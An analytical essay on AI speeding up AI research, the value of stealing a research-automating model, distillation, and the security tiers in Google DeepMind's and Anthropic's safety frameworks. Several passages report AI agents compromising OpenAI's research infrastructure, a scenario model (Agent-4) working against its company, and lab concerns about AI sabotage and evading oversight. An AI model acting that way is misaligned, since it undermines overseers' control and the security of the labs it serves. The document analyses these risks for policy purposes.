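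Eight times as much code may also be less than eight times as useful. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same work, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and U falls to around 2. Some of the code may also be of little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to produce things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for tracking a long-running job, and Anthropic's staff may do the same. Kwa settles on about 2.5. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

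Anthropic's employees gave a higher figure. Their median answer in a March 2026 company survey was a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate. Such self-reports have a poor record. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Their tools were much weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence about the present speed-up, but it shows how far people can misjudge their own. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

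OpenAI has a more direct measure of research activity, the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August 2026. The company says its computing power has also grown significantly since 2025. That growth would have allowed more experiments even without better agents, so both computing power and agents could have contributed to the record.

### Whether AI itself improves faster

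In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Kwa quotes the card's assessment that AI's contribution was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's overall pace of progress. Anthropic found that the speedup was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. It has not published how it reached this conclusion, so outsiders cannot check it.

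The assessment need not contradict the eightfold increase in code. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is research labour to the power of 0.55 times computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power held fixed, the three figures fit together like this:

| Quantity | Multiple | How Kwa gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 | Anthropic's own count for the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 |
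| Research output per person | 2.8 | Half of working time went into coding; no gain on other tasks |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.8 | 2.8 to the power of 0.55 |

By this formula, each researcher would have to get 3.5 times as much done to double the pace of progress. The exponents are one person's estimate. If labour matters more than they suggest, Anthropic was closer to a doubling than the table implies.

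Growth in computing power also makes the acceleration harder to observe directly. Kwa notes that computing power roughly triples each year, which by the same formula raises the pace of research 1.6-fold a year with no help from AI. A laboratory could release better models at an increasing rate even if its feedback loop were weak. To detect compounding, we would have to compare several generations of models and subtract what the additional processors and staff contributed.

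Nobody has published such a comparison, but one observation is suggestive. Anthropic calculated scores on Epoch's capability index for Mythos Preview and its predecessors. According to the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the scores rose in a straight line until Mythos Preview, whose score jumped above the line. Anthropic appeared to have made about half a year's normal progress in two months. The post raises the possibility that this was the start of a faster trend, but a single score above the line isn't enough to distinguish that from a one-off gain. A larger training run could also produce the same jump without any contribution from AI to the research.

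Cunningham and colleagues, who provide the best available estimate of the loop's strength, conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself without more staff or processors, though they appear to be strengthening. They estimate a 9 per cent gain per point on Epoch's index, while 15 per cent is needed. Their estimate is based on the survey's fourfold figure, which concerns people's output rather than progress as a whole. Using Kwa's figure of 1.8 instead reduces the gain to just under 4 per cent per point and the loop's strength from a little under 0.6 to about 0.2, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

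The verdict is less certain than it looks, because both figures average over more than a year in which agents went from occasional help to daily use. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But the growth could also raise the threshold, because if research effort has been growing faster than they assume, each unit of effort has produced less progress.

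Expert opinion cannot replace these measurements. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. The sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited largely through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and through personal recommendations.

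Forecasts can seem further apart than they are because they predict different things. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey in which experts gave a 20 per cent chance, and forecasters with strong track records 8 per cent, that effective computing power (processors combined with better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's prediction concerns the share of work automated, while the survey concerns the speed of progress, so both events or only one of them could happen.

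The laboratories have most of the missing data. In an October 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues found that, besides the missing figures on AI-generated ideas, there was no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI automates or on the computing power used for AI-directed experiments. Anthropic's index begins to measure the share automated, but it is a prototype from a single company, and OpenAI's figures measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues would also like laboratories to publish how much computing power they have used for training since 2024 and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. It would also be easy to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power and with both. Their answers would help show whether labour or computing power is the bottleneck.

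### What a thief would gain from the same model

Even perfect data from a laboratory would not be enough to calculate a thief's research multiplier. Anthropic's eightfold increase is relative to 2021–2024, when coding agents hardly existed, but a thief today can use models that anyone can download. If those models make its researchers twice as productive, and a stolen model would instead make them 2.8 times as productive, the theft would raise their productivity by a factor of only 1.4. By Greenblatt's formula, the thief's progress would then be 1.2 times as fast.

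This factor grows if laboratories stop releasing their best research models. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use, four expected companies to release them, and six thought it would depend. Those who expected secrecy mostly cited competitive advantage or the limited supply of processors. If they are right, the legal alternatives to theft will fall further behind, and a stolen copy will be worth more.

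The thief also needs processors to run the model. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use consumed over $600 of AI output a day at customer prices, and the top tenth consumed over $7,000. For an organisation of 1,000 researchers, $600 a day each comes to about $150 million a year. A thief would pay for hardware and electricity instead of OpenAI's prices, but processors that run agents can't run experiments at the same time. If the thief had to divert half of its processors to agents, the speed-up would fall from 1.8-fold to 1.3-fold under Greenblatt's formula. A large laboratory can supply the same number of researchers with agents using a much smaller share of its processors.

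A thief could gain less or more from a stolen model than the laboratory that built it, depending on the thief's staff. Experienced researchers at OpenAI step in when an agent goes wrong, and a team that can't recognise a dead end would lose more time to it. But the agents are strongest at engineering, so a group with good ideas and few skilled programmers might gain more from the model than a laboratory that already employs hundreds.

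A thief who takes only the weights also lacks the laboratory's code and data. Some of the gain at OpenAI comes from agents that fix problems in its internal research systems, and one support team has stopped holding help sessions. The thief would have to build its own systems, though it could use the model to do so. Data may be harder to replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, including the expensive data used to refine a model after its main training run. If that is right, the thief could have plenty of automated researchers and still lack the data to train a better model.

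A thief can ignore safety controls that slow the owner's research. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a training system, and the computing power going into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, dropped sharply. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure environments, and within a week Astra's share of the processors used for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so the restrictions barely reduced the total amount of this research, but they did slow work with Astra, which a thief with a copy could have continued at full speed.

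The thief may also soon be able to steal the code. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI agents doing research inside a laboratory have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of one of these agents could copy all three. Laboratories are giving such agents more of their work, even though no one has yet shown that the gains from using them compound.

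## The stolen model in the AI 2027 scenario and how long its advantage would last

The laboratories' figures are for models that still need people for much of the research. To estimate the effects of stealing a model that needs them less, we have to guess how research would go once such models exist. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) makes such a guess month by month for two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It draws on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), adds each company's security level and how much AI speeds up its research.

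### The theft and what follows

In AI 2027, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as they would without AI. AI 2027 calls this figure the progress multiplier. It accounts for the time experiments take but leaves out growth in computing power, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress.

By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3, and DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese intelligence agencies believe they could steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that may be out of reach by then, and they decide to wait. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and keeps it for internal use. China steals it in February, and OpenBrain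 finds out almost immediately.

DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, and its chips are worse on average and of mixed types. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that Agent-2 itself helps DeepCent solve most of the resulting software problems within a month or so, but DeepCent is still short of chips. In August 2027 China has 10 per cent of the world's computing power, OpenBrain has 20 per cent, and all American companies together have 70 per cent. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. Its spies routinely get algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has little use for them because it has no notable AI project of its own.

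By August the theft has helped to cut DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain from six months to two. We can approximate a world without the theft, which neither document describes, by assuming that DeepCent stays six months behind. Its multiplier would then always equal OpenBrain's from six months earlier. The first two columns of multipliers below are Dean's, and the other two follow from this assumption.

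| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent with the theft | DeepCent without it | DeepCent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | under 2 | more than 2 times |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 3 | 3.3 times |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 20 times |

DeepCent's gain from the theft, measured against where it would have been without the stolen model, compounds even though OpenBrain goes from 1.25 times DeepCent's pace in April to 5 times in December. Assuming a constant six-month lag without the theft may understate this gain, because a company with half the processors would probably fall further behind as research accelerated.

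A lag in months also becomes misleading when progress speeds up. After the theft, DeepCent is fewer months behind OpenBrain than it was in late 2026, but its technology is further behind. The six-month lag of late 2026, when OpenBrain's multiplier was between 1.5 and 2, was worth 9 to 12 months of progress at the pace people would manage without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier then rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so in those two months it makes between 20 and 50 months' worth of progress at that pace.

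Some of the harm from the theft comes from how the owner reacts to a smaller lead. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4, the company's newest model, is working against the company. The team asks to stop using the model until it understands why. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. With a six-month lead, the leaders could have paused for three months and still been ahead.

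### What the scenario takes for granted

The scenario assumes that the theft succeeds, which is plausible for a state attacking a company at SL3. At a workshop on AI security in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model before 2030, though this was a small group already worried about the problem. The scenario also assumes that China gets only one set of weights, because OpenBrain restricts connections out of its data centres after the theft and reaches SL4 by August. OpenBrain reaches SL5 in December, ten months after the theft.

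Dean expects American companies to aim for SL3 in 2026 partly because a lead in research speed "has the ability to compound". This is also the argument for protecting models that automate research, but Dean expects it to move companies only to SL3. A rule requiring SL5 for such models would have helped OpenBrain only if it had applied before Agent-2 existed, when AI was at most doubling the pace of progress.

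The value of the theft depends most on the assumed acceleration. By August 2027 OpenBrain's AI can do all the thinking that AI research requires, and the multiplier is 25. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for that point is 8, within a range of 2 to 32, so 25 is high but plausible. The rise to 1,000 in the next four months requires each improvement to greatly speed up the next. The scenario does allow for scarce processors. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking 50 times as fast as a person raise the pace only about 50-fold. But how much this scarcity slows progress is an assumption of the scenario. The compounding gain in the table follows from that assumption, so it is not evidence that real gains would compound.

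AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and says the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. In July 2025, its authors pushed back their median forecast for an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding by a year and a half, though they still regarded 2027 as a serious possibility.

The scenario's multipliers for 2026 have held up fairly well so far. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.8, between the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026 and Dean's 2 for December. This comparison covers only the period before the acceleration starts. If the events of 2027 took five years instead of one, a free equivalent of Agent-2 might well arrive before DeepCent had used the stolen copy to build anything much better.

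### How soon anyone can download something as good

The wait for a free equivalent of a stolen model depends on how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured this lag for January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capability index and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. Epoch's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

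Epoch warns that these figures may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret. Their developers may be tuning them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a blog post that compares results on 17 tests, finds the same pattern. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. The lag is four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Few tests cover every important model, so these estimates depend on the authors' judgment of which comparisons were fair. The post also notes that outside companies sometimes host open-weight models badly, which would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

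Later results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* fall between these figures. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on hacking ability, and in September open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

None of this measures how much a model speeds up AI research. The blog Interconnects AI points out that Epoch's index tests coding with a simple standard setup, without the specialised tools that developers train their models to use. Research agents depend on such tools, so the lag in useful research ability could be longer or shorter than the lag on the index.

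We can still work out roughly what a few months are worth. Suppose the stolen model makes the thief's research k times as fast as the best free model would, and a free model catches up after T months. If the thief uses the stolen model without improving it, the theft saves

(k − 1) × T

months of work at the thief's ordinary pace. For a thief whose researchers already get twice as much done with free models, k was about 1.2 by Greenblatt's formula. The theft then saves a little over three weeks if T is four months, and two months if T is ten. That is a poor return on an operation that a state may be able to carry out only once.

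### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers can also get some of a rival model's abilities without stealing its weights. They train a weaker model on the stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

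In a June letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic said that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had run the largest distillation campaign it knew of. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a former research director at a Chinese AI company as saying that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly. On 8 September three American security agencies issued a joint advisory about industrial-scale distillation. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that Anthropic says it has disrupted further campaigns from seven Chinese laboratories since its first disclosure in February, and that China calls the American claims unfounded.

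The accusations come from the Chinese firms' American competitors and the US government, and even if they are all true, we don't know how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions speculation that distillation explains the rapid progress of DeepSeek in 2025 and of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026. Both remained somewhat less capable than the best American models.

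If distillation works well, it lowers the value of stealing any model whose owner sells access to it. A rival can instead pay for the model's answers and train on them, and protecting the weights does not prevent this. The owner can close suspicious accounts, but Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers also acquire logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts.

Distillation may also be one reason the open-weight lag is so short. In that case, laboratories that stop distillation will lengthen the lag and make their own weights more attractive to thieves, so they should expect more attempts to steal them.

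Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so it works only on models the copier can query. Anthropic says the distillation campaigns it disrupted targeted its generally available models. DeepCent could have trained on the answers of Agent-1, which OpenBrain had released, but it had to steal the weights to get Agent-2, which OpenBrain had not released.

### When a few months are worth more

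Stealing a model before its release also gives the thief a longer advantage than public comparisons suggest, because those comparisons count from the release date. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, which was about as capable. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the true gap was wider, since OpenAI had probably had something as good as R1 for some time before it released o1. They note that laboratories often release a model a few months after getting their internal results. If a laboratory uses a model privately for three months and a free equivalent appears six months after the release, a thief who takes the model on the first day of private use has it for nine months before the equivalent appears.

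A laboratory could make the advantage last even longer by never releasing the model. In the scenario, OpenBrain cites the danger of automated research as a reason not to tell the public about it, so the public's view of what AI can do falls further behind. Epoch gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons why real laboratories do not always release their most capable models. Only the laboratories know whether those models are far ahead of the ones on sale or just slightly better.

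The more important reply is that the thief can improve the stolen model. Once a free model matches Agent-2, the stolen copy gives DeepCent no further research advantage, but DeepCent may have built something better by then. In the scenario, OpenBrain's American competitors wait until July 2027, five months after the theft, to release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. These come too late to cancel DeepCent's gain, because by August its research is going 10 times as fast as it would without AI, compared with the threefold speed-up that Agent-2 gave OpenBrain at the start of the year.

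This reply depends on the returns parameter. If r is well below 1, DeepCent's successors to Agent-2 are only modestly better, and free models soon match those too. If r is near or above 1, five months may be enough for the thief to stay ahead of anything public. Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier, but that record doesn't settle the matter, because it comes from years when research sped up slowly. To stay four months behind a laboratory that makes a year's progress every month, they would need automated researchers and the processors to run them.

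A short lead may also matter more because of what governments would do with it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the scenario, argues that a country about to reach superintelligence three months before its rival would have a strong incentive to use it at once. It adds that the rival would have a strong incentive to prevent that, perhaps by bombing data centres. Theft could make such a conflict more likely by leaving the model's owner no time for caution, or less likely by giving the rival some hope of keeping up.

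How much SL5 helps therefore depends on whether the developer releases the model. If the developer sells access to a research-automating model, rivals can use it for their own research and perhaps distil it, and SL5 mainly stops them from removing its safeguards and running it on their own machines. If the developer keeps the model to itself, a rival state has to steal the weights or wait, and better security can delay that state by months when a delay matters most.

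## Google DeepMind's framework, which ranks automated research above other dangers

A developer that wants to protect an unreleased research model has to decide how before the model exists. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, recommends a security level for each of five dangerous abilities. The ability to automate AI research gets the highest of these levels. That level corresponds to SL4 on RAND's scale, however, so Google does not recommend the scale's strongest protection for any model.

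### The ranking

Google published the first version of the framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the latest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). The framework is built around "critical capability levels", each the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. The table compares the security levels recommended in version 3.1 with those in version 3.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

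| Danger | What a model at the threshold can do | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2 | 2+ |
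| Faster AI research | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and have already done so | 3 | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | 4 | 4 |

The numbers refer to RAND's levels, but Google adopts only RAND's goals, not its lists of measures. Level 4 therefore means stopping most standard operations by state hackers, using whatever measures Google thinks will work.

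Level 2+ is Google's own addition. It starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, through measures such as background checks, an insider-threat team and round-the-clock incident response. RAND assigns roughly these attackers to SL3, so version 3.1 narrowed the gap between misuse and faster research. The larger step is now from level 3 to level 4. Automated research is the only danger for which Google recommends protection against states.

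### Why automated research comes first

Google weighs how much strict security would hinder innovation against the harm a theft could do. For each kind of misuse, it gives a reason to go no higher than security level 2+.

Google accepts that a leak of a model's weights could be highly damaging, because defences against some biological and similar threats are hard to build. But it argues that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and are unlikely to manage a theft that takes the skills of a cybercrime syndicate. This is the weakest of its reasons, because a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them for others to use.

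States might well want a model that is good at hacking, but Google expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. It concludes that higher security is probably not worth the cost. It makes a similar argument about manipulation, where the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

Unlike models with other dangerous abilities, a model that speeds up AI research could help a thief build more powerful models that have those abilities too. Google thinks this could have a lasting effect on society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it. It still recommends only level 3 security, because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's tools and working methods. A thief with only the weights would benefit less from it, as OpenAI's experience with its internal systems also suggests.

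For full automation Google no longer makes this deduction, presumably because a model that can do all of a research team's work can also build the tools. The argument for level 4 then goes as follows:

1. A thief with the weights and enough processors could build much more capable models in a short time.
2. These could go far beyond the other thresholds and might be superhuman.
3. If nobody has an effective defence against such models, the result could be catastrophic.
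4. The weights therefore need "exceptional security", even at a substantial cost to innovation.

The third step is the most doubtful. Google trusts defenders to cope with a stolen hacking model but not with what a stolen research model might lead to. The difference makes sense if defenders can't prepare for abilities that nobody has seen yet. But the company the model was stolen from would probably see those abilities first, because it would have more processors than the thief. Even then, knowing about an attack early doesn't help much if there is no good defence against it, which Google worries is true of some biological threats. A thief could direct an automated researcher at whatever is hardest to defend against.

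Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists proliferation to malicious actors and progress too fast for institutions to keep up with among the main threats from automated research. Google does not estimate the harm in numbers, because the scenarios are abstract and unprecedented. It set the thresholds where it judged, "in a holistic sense", that models would need stronger safeguards. The ranking is therefore an expert judgement, with no calculation behind it that outsiders could check.

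### Whether the argument needs compounding

Google's argument requires a large gain within a short time. It does not require the gain to keep widening.

The growth model shows how a fading gain could be enough. Suppose the returns parameter r is 0.5, well below the value at which gains compound, but the stolen model multiplies the thief's research labour by 100 rather than by 5, as earlier. With λ at 0.5, the thief's research is ten times as fast at first, close to Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 8 for full automation. After two years, the thief's software is 30 times as good as it would have been without the theft, which is about 15 months of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every three months. In the head-start version, where the theft raises the thief's software from 1 to 100, the gain after two years also happens to be 30-fold, but it shrinks afterwards.

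With the earlier multiplier of 5, the gain at this r was only about four months of progress, which would not take a thief far beyond the other thresholds. The argument for level 4 therefore fails if r is low and the thief also gets little extra labour from the model, for instance because the thief has few processors. Google allows for this by limiting its claim to thieves with adequate computing power.

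Compounding matters more to the choice between level 4 and level 5, because only level 5 is meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. If one stolen copy could permanently change the balance between countries, we would expect a state to make the theft one of its priorities. Google gives no reason for stopping at level 4. It may not want to recommend level 5 because RAND considered it impossible in 2024.

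### When a model reaches the thresholds

Google's definitions could delay the protection. A model reaches the threshold for faster research only after someone has used it and AI progress has sped up substantially. By then its weights have been valuable for some time. For earlier warning, Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level. It can also use its own research progress as evidence, on the grounds that no other group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. It would have to subtract the effect of added computing power from that progress.

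A model would not meet the threshold for automation if it did all of a team's work at three times the team's cost, or 95 per cent of the work at a tenth of the cost. Either model could be worth a great deal to a state that is short of skilled researchers and willing to pay. The value of a theft could therefore rise sharply while the recommendation is still level 3 or even lower.

The framework firmly schedules only one capability assessment, before a model's first release outside Google. Google checks internal models "as appropriate". This gap matters especially for research models, because a laboratory might never release its best one. Version 3.1 partly covers it by requiring Google's internal governance to approve any high-risk use inside the company of a model that has reached a research threshold. Google gives automating AI research as an example of such a use.

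Google's models have approached the lower-ranked thresholds first. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, while its overall score on research tasks was still substantially below the alert threshold for AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's summary of its tests on the next major model. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, or a lower threshold for the ability to evade human oversight. The research thresholds are not on that list. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work with humans still involved.

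For now, the recommendation closest to taking effect is level 2+. Google ranks abilities by how much a theft would matter, not by which ability arrives first, so its ranking fits the definition of a critical threshold used here. The ranking also leaves Google some time to prepare for level 4, but Google says it may not choose the specific measures until a model reaches the threshold, which is risky for any measure that takes years to build.

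### Ways to accept less than the recommended level

The levels are recommendations to all developers of leading models, and Google does not promise to reach them itself. Once a model crosses a research threshold, Google can accept the security risk of developing it further in any of these cases:

- The weights have the recommended level of security.
- Google judges the existing security adequate for another reason, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar abilities.
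- Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The last option would give the model to every potential thief, and it applies even to fully automated research. Version 3.0 listed Google's conditions for accepting a risk after the words "for example". Version 3.1 drops those words, which makes the conditions firmer, but keeps all three options.

The option to match other developers' security makes sense if an equally capable model is free to download, since nobody then needs to steal Google's. But the wording also covers models that competitors keep on their own servers, which a thief would still have to steal. If four companies all protect their research-automating models at level 2, each can justify staying there by citing the other three. Google doesn't specify whether to compare against the best-protected competitor or the worst.

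Google argues in its defence that security of this kind is a collective problem. It describes the safety and security of leading models as a global public good, and says that its recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them. Anthropic makes a similar argument. A hypothetical example shows how far this argument holds. Suppose four companies have equally good models, and a state tries once to steal each of them. Each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, and better security cuts that to 10 per cent.

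| Companies with better security | Chance that the state gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| One | 89% |
| Two | 80% |
| Three | 64% |
| All four | 34% |

The first company to improve its security lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points, and the last lowers it by 29. Every company pays the full cost of its own improvement, so none has much reason to go first. If the state targets only the least protected company instead of trying all four, the first three improvements don't lower the risk.

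The argument gets weaker as the number of companies falls. One improvement cuts the risk from 75 to 55 per cent when there are two companies, and from 50 to 10 per cent when there is only one. The first company to build a model that automates research will be the only one with such a model until others catch up. If research then speeds up as much as Google fears, a theft would do the most harm in the months before they do. There would also be no comparable model whose security the company could match, so it would have to meet the recommended level or find some other reason to call its security adequate.

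When companies are roughly level, Google's argument is a good reason to want common rules that bind all of them, but it gives each company little reason to wait, because later improvements are worth much more once somebody has made the earlier ones. Google says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That notice could help a government coordinate the companies, but only after the model exists.

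Outside reviewers mostly object to how much Google leaves to its own judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement, particularly because of level 2+, but finds the new governance section thin and external accountability limited. thezvi complains more broadly that the leading laboratories increasingly run many tests and then decide how the overall picture looks. thezvi thinks this works when a company takes safety seriously but fails completely when it only pretends to, and that the laboratories' practical decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but "no one is willing to commit to anything".

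Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, because the science of measuring these risks is still young. It adds that its actual security may often exceed the recommended minimum. If so, firmly committing to level 3 for models that speed up research might require few changes. Committing to level 4 would be harder, since Google expects that level of security to slow innovation.

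## Anthropic's policy, which moved state-level security into an industry recommendation

Google recommends protection against state hackers for models that automate AI research, but doesn't promise to provide it. Anthropic promised it from March 2025 to February 2026, then turned the promise into a recommendation to the whole industry, arguing that one company might be unable to keep it by itself. The promise and the recommendation both appear in versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that Anthropic first published in September 2023 and has revised eight times. The latest version Anthropic lists is 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026.

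### The thresholds before and after 2026

Until 2026, the policy consisted mainly of rules requiring Anthropic to adopt a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL, when a model reached the matching capability threshold. The name resembles that of RAND's levels, but Anthropic wrote its own definitions. ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most employees. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically or, since May 2025, employees who can get access to the systems that process the weights. ASL-4 would have covered theft by states, but Anthropic never worked out its details.

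Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced the first threshold for AI research. Version 2.1 split it in two, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the split.

| Version | What a model at the threshold can do | Security for its weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-3; Anthropic expected to need protection against states, especially for dramatic acceleration |
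| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | ASL-3 |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4, possibly more |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers | Roughly SL4 as a recommendation to the industry; no set level for Anthropic |

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy set slightly stricter requirements for AI research than for any other danger. They required at least ASL-4 for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. For a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 and did not mention going higher. The policy had no threshold for hacking, though Anthropic promised to keep assessing it.

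The lower research threshold had little to do with theft. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that an automated entry-level researcher was dangerous mainly because AI systems might sabotage work inside the company. On this view, protecting the weights becomes much more valuable somewhere between the two thresholds, which would make the upper one critical.

Under the policy, if Anthropic could not give a model the required ASL-3 security, even through interim measures, it would delete the model's weights and pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was ready. For higher thresholds, it promised to describe the safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that reached those thresholds.

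On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would not have required better security, because Anthropic had already activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and the next step up would have been ASL-4. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both research thresholds with a single one and moved the concern about sabotage to a separate threshold.

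### The current trigger

The new threshold covers research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, because this is easier to assess and could quickly bring about the other threats. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic determines that either of two things is true:

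1. Its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The second requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI's overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Finally, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

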